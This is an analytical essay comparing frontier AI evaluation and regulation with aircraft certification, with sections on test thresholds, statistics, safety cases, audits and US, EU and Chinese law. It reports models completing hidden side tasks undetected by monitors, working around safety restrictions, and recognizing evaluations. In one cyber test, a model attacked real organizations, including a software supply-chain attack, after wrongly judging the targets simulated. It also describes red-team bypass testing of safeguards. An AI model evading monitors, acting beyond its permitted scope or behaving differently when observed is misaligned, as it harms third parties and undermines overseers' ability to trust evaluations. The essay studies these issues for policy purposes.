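If a regulator certified frontier models, the certificate would be only as reliable as the tests behind it. Developers now run most of those tests themselves. Government institutes and nonprofits run others. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, draws on the institute's research into more than 30 frontier systems. But developers can skip these outside tests. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it to AISI. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that this was the first time Anthropic had released a model without submitting it.

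### From a score to a release decision

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how one company moves from test results to a release. Anthropic tested for dangerous capabilities mostly with Fable's extra safeguards off, to learn what the model shared by Fable and Mythos could do if those safeguards failed.

| Area | One of the tests | Mythos 5.1's result | Anthropic's decision |
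|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Turn 50 groups of known Firefox crashes into working attacks, with five tries at each | 245 successes in 250 tries | Lower of two risk tiers, but extra safeguards on the public version |
| Biology | Two long virology tasks, on which a score above 0.80 counts as notable | 0.81 and 0.87 | Treat the model as able to help make known weapons, but not new ones |
| Automated AI research | Find the causes of faults that Anthropic's engineers had already solved | Slightly below Claude Opus 5, and below the 85% expected of a full substitute for staff | Threshold not crossed |
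| Loss of control | Complete a hidden side task without a monitoring model noticing | Undetected success rates of 22% with extended reasoning off and 13.9% with it on | Risk of catastrophe "low" |

The model stayed in the lower tier despite a near-perfect cyber score. The Firefox test uses only part of the browser, without the sandbox and other defenses that protect real users, so attacks on real users would succeed less often. Anthropic reserves the upper tier for models that can run entire operations alone and develop new methods of attack, and it had not seen new methods. It added safeguards anyway because the model was getting closer to that tier.

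Biology is harder to score automatically, so Anthropic also relied on people. In one exercise, five biologists with doctorates each worked with an AI specialist for 16 hours on a plan to protect crops from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the biologists were plant-disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. Graders could not reliably tell which teams had the plant-disease specialists, and seven of nine participants said they could not have done the task without the model. In a separate exercise, experts rated the model's help with weapons scenarios from 0 to 4. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0.

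For automated research, Anthropic asks whether the model could replace all its researchers at up to five times their cost, or has dramatically sped up AI progress. It gave most weight to its staff's daily experience with the model. It skipped many of its older automated tests because recent models had already beaten the best human scores on them. Outside testers reached similar conclusions. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, judged the later Mythos 5.2 to be substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

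All these decisions involve much judgment. On a test of planning covert influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safety training scored in the range Anthropic associates with its higher risk tier. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and used simulated people to measure success. Those objections are reasonable, but Anthropic was judging its own test. By contrast, when the A380's wing broke before reaching the required load in its ground test, everyone could see that it had fallen short.

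Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes the process this way: "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." He thinks this usually leads to good decisions. He agreed that Mythos 5.2 was below the threshold for new biological weapons, though he wanted to know what score would have put it above. He disagreed about automated research. In September, Anthropic had looked for a sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI and had not found one. A few days before Mowshowitz wrote, METR had estimated the speedup inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as three. A numerical threshold does little to settle a disagreement when the measurement is too uncertain to show which side of the threshold the true value is on.

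The company can also change its thresholds, whereas an aircraft manufacturer has to agree with the FAA on changes to its certification basis. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has sections on updates to the thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Such revisions may well be improvements, since early thresholds were guesses.

### Testing without a specification

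Engineers test an aircraft part against a description of what it should do. Nobody can write such a description for a model that people use for tax questions, protein design and bedtime stories, so developers test for a few severe dangers instead. Passing these tests does not rule out dangers that the developers did not think of.

Even for the dangers its testers anticipated, a capability test may not show how much a model can do, because it finds only a minimum. On ExploitBench, a public test that breaks an attack on software into 16 steps, Mythos 5.1 completed an average of 11.80 steps. When the test software told it to keep trying each time it stopped early, the average rose to 12.61. Someone with better tools or more patience might get further. By contrast, the load a wing can hold does not depend on which engineer tests it.

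A model can also score below its ability on a test. Anthropic did much of its biology testing on an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 that was trained without the usual refusals, but that version still occasionally refused or underperformed. The company thought the effect was too small to change its conclusions.

### Ten thousand harmless attempts

Suppose a tester picks 10,000 requests at random from those a model will receive, and none leads to serious harm. By the 3/*n* rule, the true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000. If people use the model a billion times, that rate would mean about 300,000 cases of serious harm. Through monitoring, Anthropic detected Mythos 5.1 working around safety restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions during internal use. At just under that rate, a billion completions would include almost 100,000 such cases. Anthropic says the model was trying to finish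 the user's task in the cases the company saw.

The bound of 3 in 10,000 also assumes that future requests will resemble the ones in the sample. Attackers can make that assumption false by searching for a safeguard's weakest point, a problem that turbulence doesn't pose for a wing. If a bypass appears in one of every ten million random requests, a test of 10,000 has about a 0.1% chance of including it. But an attacker who finds it can use it every time and publish it for others to use. The rate of harm then depends on how many people want to cause harm, which the random test did not measure.

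Testers also attack a model's safeguards. In one of Anthropic's tests of Fable, another AI model acts as the attacker. It has a concrete goal that software can check, and it can call the protected model up to 400 times. Anthropic rates any bypass by how much it helps an attacker, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could discover it. The company found no critical-severity bypass in Fable 5.1 and concluded that defeating the safeguards was extremely difficult but possible.

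This kind of testing measures an attacker's effort and cannot give a probability of harm. In AISI's testing up to late 2025, the time its experts needed to find a general bypass rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, but they found some way past the safeguards of every system they tested. A certificate could reasonably state a result in hours, much as the American testing company UL rates safes by how many minutes they resist experts with tools. But unlike a burglar, who has to repeat the work on every safe, an attacker can copy a successful bypass without further effort.

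### Models that recognize a test

An aircraft flies the same way whether or not an inspector is on board, but Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. American regulators made this public in 2015. A capable AI model can often recognize a test without being programmed to, by inferring from details of the situation that it is being tested.

In a British government test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model acts as its developer intends (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Testers therefore saw very little behavior free of that suspicion, so good results from the test are weaker evidence about ordinary use. The figure does not mean that the suspicion made the model behave better in 96% of cases.

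Anthropic has tried to measure how recognizing a test affects a model's behavior by examining activity inside the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that a judging model scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and that a score of 6 or more means recognizing a test seems to have influenced a particular choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic's account gives little indication of whether those choices became safer or more harmful, or by how much. Testers also can't rely on a model to express its suspicion in writing. Anthropic said Mythos 5's awareness of tests was significant but "not always verbalized."

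Suspicion can also make behavior worse. In a cyber test in July 2026, AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately gave the model internet access, its standard practice at the time, and the public version's cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it attempted a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people rely on.

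Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They advise testers to treat harmful behavior as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning describes the targets as simulated. That seems right, since a developer could otherwise dismiss almost any bad result as a misunderstanding.

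The incident also shows that small tests are much better at finding a common fault than at ruling one out. Nine of the 43 runs were bad, which gives an estimated rate of about 21%, with a plausible range of roughly 11% to 35%. If all 43 had been clean, the rate could still have been as high as 7%.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests afterward. It resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October, after tightening internet access and adding real-time monitoring, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Cutting a test off from the internet makes it safer for everyone else but less like real use, which may make it easier for a model to recognize that it is being tested. Telling a model that it is in a simulation does not protect outsiders. In four earlier incidents, according to findings Anthropic published, Claude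 was told during an outside partner's tests that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected.

### Changes after the test

The FAA tests an aircraft that matches the approved design, but AI testers often work with a version of the model that differs slightly from the one released. METR's conclusions about Mythos 5.2 concern an early version and date from September 23, almost seven weeks before the release on November 9.

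A model's safeguards can also change while its abilities stay much the same. Fable 5 blocked many requests to look for flaws in software, but Fable 5.1 allows them when the user has the source code. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code and attackers often do not. The change makes the product more useful and may be sensible, but an approval of Fable 5's safeguards would not cover Fable 5.1's.

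Tests of Opus 5.5 are further evidence that an approval would have to cover a model's safeguards as well as its weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison when tested as an agent without its additional production safeguards. Opus 5.5 also matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released only three weeks earlier, on every cyber test in the document. A regulator that needed even six months to certify each model would have been working on one that its developer had already surpassed.

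### Where AI models are easier to test

In other respects, AI testers have large advantages over aircraft testers. Copies of a model have the same weights, so testers need not worry about manufacturing defects that affect some copies and not others. They can also run thousands of copies at once without endangering a crew, although the internet incidents show that other people may still need protection.

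Demonstrating a failure rate of one in a billion takes about three billion trials without a failure, which is impossible with aircraft but may be affordable with a model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $40 per million tokens of output, a token being a word or part of one. If each trial produced 1,000 tokens, three billion trials would cost about $120 million for output alone, less than it commonly costs to certify an airliner. Trials of long tasks, in which a model works for hours with other software, would cost far more.

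The results would also have to be judged. If another model judged all three billion trials and raised a false alarm once in a million, people would have 3,000 false alarms to check. Missed failures would be more serious, because they would look like clean results. The trials would still only sample the requests that testers thought of, so this method works better for accidental failures than for attacks.

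Developers can also monitor a model after release. When Anthropic searched its records for other incidents like the four it knew about, Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged. The search found the four known cases and no others of similar or greater severity. No airline could review its past flights that thoroughly. But AISI reported in December 2026 that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

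If monitoring finds a serious problem, a developer that hosts the model can withdraw it within hours, as happened with Fable 5. Aviation rules require most of the evidence before an aircraft carries its first paying passenger, partly because a crash cannot be undone. A regulator could accept somewhat weaker evidence for a hosted model whose mistakes are reversible, and require stronger evidence for one that could help someone make a biological weapon. It would have to require even stronger evidence for published weights, because the developer can neither monitor nor recall them.

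### Safety cases and audits

A test result needs an argument to connect it to a claim about safety. A safety case sets out that argument by stating a claim, such as "this system is safe enough for this use," dividing it into smaller claims, and giving the evidence for each. British regulators required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Safety cases suit AI because they do not require a complete specification of the product. The developer must also write down its assumptions, which critics can challenge.

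Anthropic's *Risk Report* takes this form in addressing the danger that a model might act against its developer's intentions. The first of its eight main claims is that models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. Another is that severe, widespread faults unknown to the company are very unlikely. The report lists as a limitation the possibility that models recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

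This structure helps most clearly when the evidence changes, because readers who disagree can see which step to question. Mythos 5.1 was Anthropic's first model to outperform Mythos Preview at avoiding detection in the company's tests, which bears on the first claim. Anthropic answered that it had since adopted a stronger monitoring model, and that Mythos 5.1 was not significantly better able to undermine the oversight now in place. The company had already raised its overall rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" in August because of the incidents during cyber testing.

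A safety case can also give false comfort. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had missed a serious fire hazard. Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. A developer that wants to release a model is similarly tempted to look for evidence that supports a conclusion it has already reached.

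Independent auditors can reduce that temptation if they see enough information. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the first, which Brundage and colleagues consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess particular systems. At the second, the near-term goal proposed for the leading developers, auditors see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out audits at the top two levels, for technical and organizational reasons.

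METR's work on Mythos 5.1 shows how far current practice is from certification. METR had ten business days of access to the model, a questionnaire, an interview with one staff member and Anthropic's own scores on 212 benchmarks. It said it was not trying to verify whether the model complied with any particular threshold in the company's policies. For Mythos 5.2, METR worked without pay and wrote the first draft of its summary, but Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it. This arrangement gives outsiders a useful second opinion, whereas the FAA makes a finding for which it is legally responsible and can refuse the certificate.

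Audits also have to be updated as the product changes. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want periodic examinations of things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions. They also want new reviews after a release or serious incident, and automated monitoring between reviews.

### Machine learning in aircraft

Aviation regulators have begun to face the same problem. Manufacturers want to use machine learning for tasks such as recognizing a runway from camera images. The usual software standard calls for tracing each part of a component's behavior to a written requirement, which nobody can do when the component learned its behavior from examples.

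The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates "learned" AI, which stops changing before it enters service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in use. The manufacturer can test a learned system, record its exact version and treat any later training as a change to the design. Test evidence for a learning system starts to go out of date as soon as the aircraft enters service. The roadmap favors gaining experience with lower-risk uses first.

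EASA's 2024 guidance for machine learning takes the same approach and covers only models that are frozen when the agency approves them. The applicant defines the conditions in which the component will work, such as weather, lighting and runway types. The applicant must show that its training and test data represent those conditions and that the model performs well on data it has not seen. During flight, the system should detect when conditions fall outside those the applicant defined.

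In November 2025, EASA proposed formal specifications based on this work and took comments until February 2026. The specifications cover systems that assist people or work with them, but not yet more independent ones. A second set of proposals is meant to apply them to particular areas of aviation. So in 2026, manufacturers still had to settle much of the detail with regulators one project at a time, as they do for other novel features.

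A frontier model usually meets the first of these conditions because its weights stay fixed between versions, though its instructions, tools and stored notes about a user may change. The defined range of use is harder to meet. A runway detector has to handle fog and glare, but a general-purpose model accepts any request someone can type. A developer could get closer to the aviation approach by seeking approval for one bounded use, such as summarizing medical records inside a hospital's own system, where it could collect representative data and block all other uses.

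## Laws and proposals that treat released models differently from models under development

A developer that trains a model and keeps it to itself has few legal duties anywhere, but it takes on more when outsiders can use the model. Laws in force in the European Union, China and California make this distinction, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. Chinese officials vet public AI services before launch, while the other governments mostly require developers to assess their own models and report what they find.

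### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not apply to research, testing or development before a company places an AI system or model on the market or puts it into service. Placing it on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time as part of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. A free chatbot labeled "experimental" would normally count, as would a limited preview with paying customers.

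The Act is less clear about internal use. It counts a company's own first use of a system as putting it into service, so it can cover a tool that no outsider uses. But the main duties of frontier developers concern models, not systems. According to the Act's introductory recitals, these duties should not apply to a model used only for internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company whose unreleased model writes much of the software it sells might struggle to argue that this work is not essential to its product.

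The provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market must document it and publish a summary of its training data. If training used more than 10^25 operations, the law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. It must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold, which may be before release. The model does not need the Commission's approval, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers and to demand that they restrict or withdraw a model.

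The Act is stricter about uses it classes as high-risk. Software that ranks job applicants, for example, will have to be assessed for conformity with the Act before it goes on sale, though its maker can usually do the assessment. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for most of these uses to December 2027.

The research exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the rules for such testing are the closest thing in AI law to an experimental certificate. A company that wants to try its unfinished hiring software on real applicants must send a test plan to a national authority. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the company may normally treat the plan as approved. The test can last up to six months and can be extended once by up to six more. The applicants must normally give informed consent and can withdraw at any time. The company must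 also be able to reverse or disregard the software's decisions about them, whereas in aviation the harm to someone in a crash cannot be reversed.

The Act also provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which a company develops or tests a system under an authority's supervision. A company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined for violating the Act, but it remains liable for any damage to others. Both arrangements suit a product with a defined use and identifiable test subjects, but they would be less useful for a general-purpose model whose main danger is to people outside the test.

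### China

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. A Chinese developer can therefore use a very capable model internally without having any duties under these measures.

A provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities before launching a public service that could influence opinion or mobilize people. In practice, the provider submits its test results, officials may test the service themselves, and the provider must wait for their acceptance before launching, although the law calls this a filing. Services built on a model that has already passed can use a simpler local registration, much as a manufacturer building an aircraft to an approved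 design doesn't have to prove the design again.

A 2024 Chinese technical standard set numerical pass marks for generative AI providers. Providers had to sample at least 1,000 questions from a larger test bank, and at least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable. In a separate test, the model had to refuse at least 95% of the questions that it should not answer. The risks covered included discrimination and content that threatened the political order. Western frontier AI laws lack a numerical standard like this. However, the Chinese standard was designed mainly to control the content that chatbots give the public, and a model that is very good at hacking could still meet it.

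### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. They must publish a report on a new model by the time they deploy it. Deploying means making the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A developer can therefore give the model to an outside tester without publishing a report. The label "experimental" makes no difference, so Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card in March 2025 would probably be illegal under this law if the model crossed the compute threshold.

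Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework, which must cover the risks of using models internally. They must send the state summaries of those risks, normally every three months. California does not decide whether a model is safe enough to release, but it can seek up to $1 million per violation from a company that fails to publish what the law requires or breaks its own framework.

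New York's legislature passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version prohibited deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment, except for training and evaluation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amended law closely follows California's disclosure-based approach. Large developers must file a statement with a new office in the state's financial regulator and report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

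Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315. It differs from the other two laws mainly in requiring independent third-party audits, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Amodei, whose company supported all three laws, describes them as transparency legislation and now considers transparency insufficient.

| Law | What triggers the main duties | What happens before release | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
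| EU AI Act | Supplying a model in the EU, free or for payment | Developer assesses the model and notifies the Commission above 10^25 operations; no approval | Largely exempt if inessential to outside products |
| China's interim measures | Offering a service to the mainland public | Developer files an assessment and, in practice, waits for acceptance | Exempt |
| California's SB 53 | Training above 10^26 operations, then deployment to a third party | Developer publishes a report; no approval | Large developers assess the risks and send summaries to the state |
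| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as California | Developer publishes a report; no approval | Much the same as California |

Moving an aircraft from experimental to certified status changes what its owner may do with it, while deploying a model in California mostly changes what the developer has to publish.

### *Certified Safe*, a translation of type certification

In 2024, *Certified Safe* outlined what FAA-style approval of frontier models might involve at each stage. It described a hypothetical Federal AI Administration, perhaps inside the Department of Energy, with the power to approve both training and release.

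A developer planning to use more than 10^26 operations would first report this to the agency. It would then apply for authorization to train, describing the model's design, data, intended users and security. It would also predict how well the model would perform at various checkpoints (versions saved during training), and these predictions would determine how much protection the model needed. The developer would pay for unnecessary security if it guessed too high and risk a pause if it guessed too low. The agency could stop the run if the model already matched the world's best a third of the way through training and was expected to improve much further.

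The FAA has no such control over the construction of prototypes. *Certified Safe* proposed it for AI because someone could steal a model before the AI agency had considered its release.

During training, the agency and the developer would agree on the model's certification basis and a plan for testing each requirement. If a model unexpectedly learned to navigate the internet, they might add a special condition requiring it to respect websites' limits on automated visitors. *Certified Safe* called for each requirement to be specific and testable, and for the full list to cover everything that mattered. It did not propose such a list, which it said would probably be longer than the report.

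After training, the developer would run the tests and argue that the results met each requirement. The agency would have full access to the model and repeat a sample of the tests, preferably without telling the developer in advance which ones. If the model failed, the developer could supply more evidence, change the model or ask to release it for a narrower use. A developer that changed the model would have to repeat a large share of the tests.

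A successful developer would receive a deployment card listing the permitted uses, and any other deployment would be illegal. Internal use could have its own category, with fewer requirements on matters such as bias if only trusted employees used the model. After release, the developer would have to keep testing the model, report incidents and admit inspectors.

No government has adopted this scheme. Its compute threshold came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. No model exceeded the threshold when *Certified Safe* appeared. California and New York have since written the same threshold into law.

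The timetable in *Certified Safe* fits current practice less well. It assumed that each developer would release a new generation every one to two years, and proposed saving time by negotiating requirements during the months of training. Anthropic now releases some models only weeks apart, so an agency would need a standard list of requirements before each project began, and nobody has written one.

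### Where approval fits AI poorly

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examined whether approval regulation could work for AI, using drug regulation by the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as their model. They define approval regulation as mandatory testing combined with a regulator's veto. The veto gives companies a reason to test properly. It also gives them a reason to behave well after one product is approved, because they will need approval for the next.

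This works for drugs partly because a regulator can identify the product. A molecule stays the same, so results from thousands of patients can be combined. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that a regulator could identify a modified AI model as easily. They also point out that a failed drug can usually be stored without much danger, whereas someone may steal an unreleased model and use it. Approval at the point of sale would come too late to prevent that.

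Drug regulators also know roughly what to look for. Many drugs strain the liver, and researchers can measure the damage well. People who test AI may not be able to assign probabilities to the harms they can list, and they may fail to imagine others. Financial regulators ran stress tests before the 2008 crisis, but their scenarios didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

Regulators also have to find out whether companies carry out the tests. Five years after the FDA approved a group of new drugs in 2008, their makers had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies. This suggests that approving a model early because its developer promises later tests would be risky, even with an experienced regulator. *An FDA for AI?* also cites more than 60,000 bank examiners in American government agencies, far more people than any government employs to examine AI developers.

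These are arguments about readiness, and Carpenter and Ezell say they do not conclude that approval is impossible. The FDA began without a veto over ordinary drugs. A 1906 law let the government inspect drugs and remove them after they went on sale. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and proof of effectiveness became mandatory in 1962. Regulators could similarly learn from AI reporting laws what a later approval system should test, though the paper acknowledges that the worst accidents might do irreversible damage before regulators had learned enough.

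Manufacturers constantly modify their aircraft, and the FAA has to decide which changes need new evidence. In this respect, aircraft resemble AI models more than molecules do.

### Anthropic's proposal is looser than its aviation analogy

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei argued that frontier models, like airplanes, should have to be tested and audited, and that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails. He limited this power to risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three.

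The legislative proposal his company published with the essay (Anthropic, 2026) offers several ways of doing this. It would require large developers to test their models for the four risks and publish a risk report at least every six months. Each developer would regularly engage at least one independent evaluator, which would have access to the developer's most capable models and publish a review of the developer's latest risk report. The proposal does not require the evaluator to finish this review before a model goes on sale.

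A government agency could then act in four situations:

- the developer had not completed or published the required documents or evaluation;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation had found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards.

The agency might fine the developer or forbid it to deploy further models until it had corrected the violation. In extreme cases, it could restrict a model already in use. Legislators could also require the agency to seek any of these remedies in court, with a faster procedure or temporary restrictions if the danger was imminent. Another option would let the agency act only on one of the four listed violations, not on its own judgment of the risk.

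Under these options, a developer could release a model first, and the agency would have to establish a violation to stop it. Anthropic leaves the choice to legislators and suggests that they could start with a lighter system. Its reasons for limiting the agency's discretion are stronger after the dispute over Fable 5, which began days after Amodei's essay appeared. But these options would not require the company to earn a certificate, as a certification system does.

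The proposal treats limited previews differently from general release. A developer would have to publish a system card for a more capable model only when deploying it "for general access." The risk reports, due every six months, would cover every model served to outsiders and any substantially riskier model used internally. A preview like Project Glasswing could therefore begin without a system card, but the developer would have to discuss the model in its next risk report.

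### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would also rely on private experts, but it would let the government stop development and internal use. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill in July 2026. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a transparency report before or when deploying it. Developers with higher revenue and spending would also need a safety framework and an annual audit of whether they followed it.

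The bill would require the largest developers to hire an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. The organization would judge whether a developer's safety practices were good enough, as well as whether the developer followed them. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a supporter of the bill, compares a compliance audit to checking that a student has answered the essay question, and verification to grading the argument. Each developer would choose its own verifier, which would report to the government every six months.

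A verifier could not block a model, but if it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. If the developer demanded a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order there, and the developer could then go to court. Violations could cost $10 million a day.

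Unlike the June letter to Anthropic, an order under the bill would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. Such an order would also be the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That would make it harder to use export controls as the government did against Fable 5, though officials might argue that they were acting on other grounds.

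The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses almost the same definition of deployment as California. It defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as publishing the weights or letting customers train the model further, that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write detailed criteria. As with changes to an aircraft, the effect on risk would matter more than the size of the change.

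The bill's safety standard requires developers to reduce risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $100 billion but had a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $50 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $50 billion, so on a simple calculation the model would pass. Aviation has no equivalent standard, and the FAA does not allow an airliner a higher rate of catastrophic failures just because it is especially useful. A verifier would also have to estimate both the benefits and the risk, and the result would probably be uncertain, since the estimates in developers' own risk reports are disputed.

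### More government, or more industry

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the nonprofit that criticized the White House's secret framework, wants government examiners to do the testing from the start. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* argues that no healthy market of private verifiers exists yet. Private firms could take over some of the work later, but only the government would judge whether a company's safety framework was adequate. The plan borrows from the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks, in which examiners follow a bank continuously instead of approving each new product.

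Under the plan, the regulator would set minimum standards and update them periodically, without ever lowering the required margin of safety. Each developer's framework would also have to specify when the company must stop development or deployment. If the standards did not cover an urgent danger, named senior officials could halt a model at once. Their order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

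ARI defines deployment to include internal use, so its standards and examinations would apply before any outsider had access to a model. Developers would also file confidential quarterly reports on how far AI had automated their research. Of the 2026 plans compared here, this one most directly addresses companies that get much of a model's value without releasing it.

| Proposal | Who tests | Who can block a model | What it covers | Internal use |
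|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay | A government agency or authorized private body | The government, after a third party's assessment | Models above a compute threshold | No separate rule |
| Anthropic's framework | The developer and an independent evaluator | An agency or a court, depending on the option | Developers of models above 10^25 operations with over $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending | Risk reports include substantially riskier internal models |
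| FRONTIER Act | The developer; licensed private verifiers assess the largest companies | The Secretary of Commerce, for limited periods | Models above 10^26 operations, with more duties for bigger companies | Emergency orders can stop it |
| ARI's plan | Government examiners, possibly joined later by private ones | Senior officials for 72 hours, then subject to a court | Developers that train above 10^26 operations and spend $100 million a year on training | Counts as deployment |

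ARI notes that OpenAI and Google have each published a blueprint for federal legislation. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a standards body funded by the industry. Pooled funding, which Anthropic's framework also mentions, would avoid having each developer pay the people who judge it. But a developer could ignore such a body unless a law or a contract made its findings binding.

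### Costs, capture and political abuse

Any approval process costs a small company proportionally more than a large one. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that its scheme might be too burdensome for small or new firms, which might need subsidies. The 2026 proposals instead exempt most of these firms. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says the bill's spending thresholds are meant to spare smaller innovators unnecessary federal red tape. The bill requires a verifier only for companies that have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years.

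That answers much of the concern about startups, but King points out that a company could spend well over $10 billion on research before earning any revenue and still not need a verifier. He would let either revenue or spending trigger the requirement. He also objects that officials could raise the bill's compute threshold but not lower it, even though better methods may produce equally capable models with less computation. Both changes seem sensible, since a model's danger does not depend on whether its maker has customers yet.

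Established companies may still benefit from rules that only they can afford to follow. They know the regulators, supply much of the expertise and can shape the tests around their own methods. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval may even work best in an industry with few companies, because they are easier to watch. If so, the regulator would have a reason to tolerate the concentration that critics fear. The proposals' high thresholds reduce the disadvantage for firms far from the frontier, but not for a competitor about to cross them.

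Private verifiers can be captured as well. King expects competition to improve them, since no developer would want one with a reputation for being slow or incompetent. But a developer would have reason to prefer a verifier that asked few questions. The FRONTIER Act would let the government revoke a verifier's license if models it approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a proper fix. Anthropic suggests assigning highly rated evaluators to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. Random assignment would be a stronger protection, because a verifier could not win business by being lenient.

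An official with the power to block a model could also use it to punish a company for its politics. The events of June 2026 showed that this risk is not just theoretical. Anthropic's proposal would require the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standards and let developers challenge its decisions in court quickly. The FRONTIER Act and ARI's plan rely mainly on short orders and court review to prevent such abuse. But under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would both issue the orders and appoint the official who licenses the verifiers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes how little the bill provides for that official's office. Without enough experts of its own, the office would have to rely on what companies tell it, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX.

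Some critics think regulators should focus on companies or uses instead of models. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, argued in 2025 for rules triggered by features of a company, such as its spending on AI research. Such rules can cover the company's security and internal use before it has a finished product. They also avoid arguments about whether a modified model is new. The FRONTIER Act partly follows this approach, because its verifiers would continuously assess a company's practices rather than certify each model.

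Regulating uses would give testers something definite to check. But a criminal would not apply for permission to use a model in an attack, and a hospital regulator would have no reason to test whether the model can hack. Rules for uses can therefore supplement a check on dangerous general capabilities but not replace it. Regulating companies is more promising, though users would still need to know what had been shown about the model they were using.

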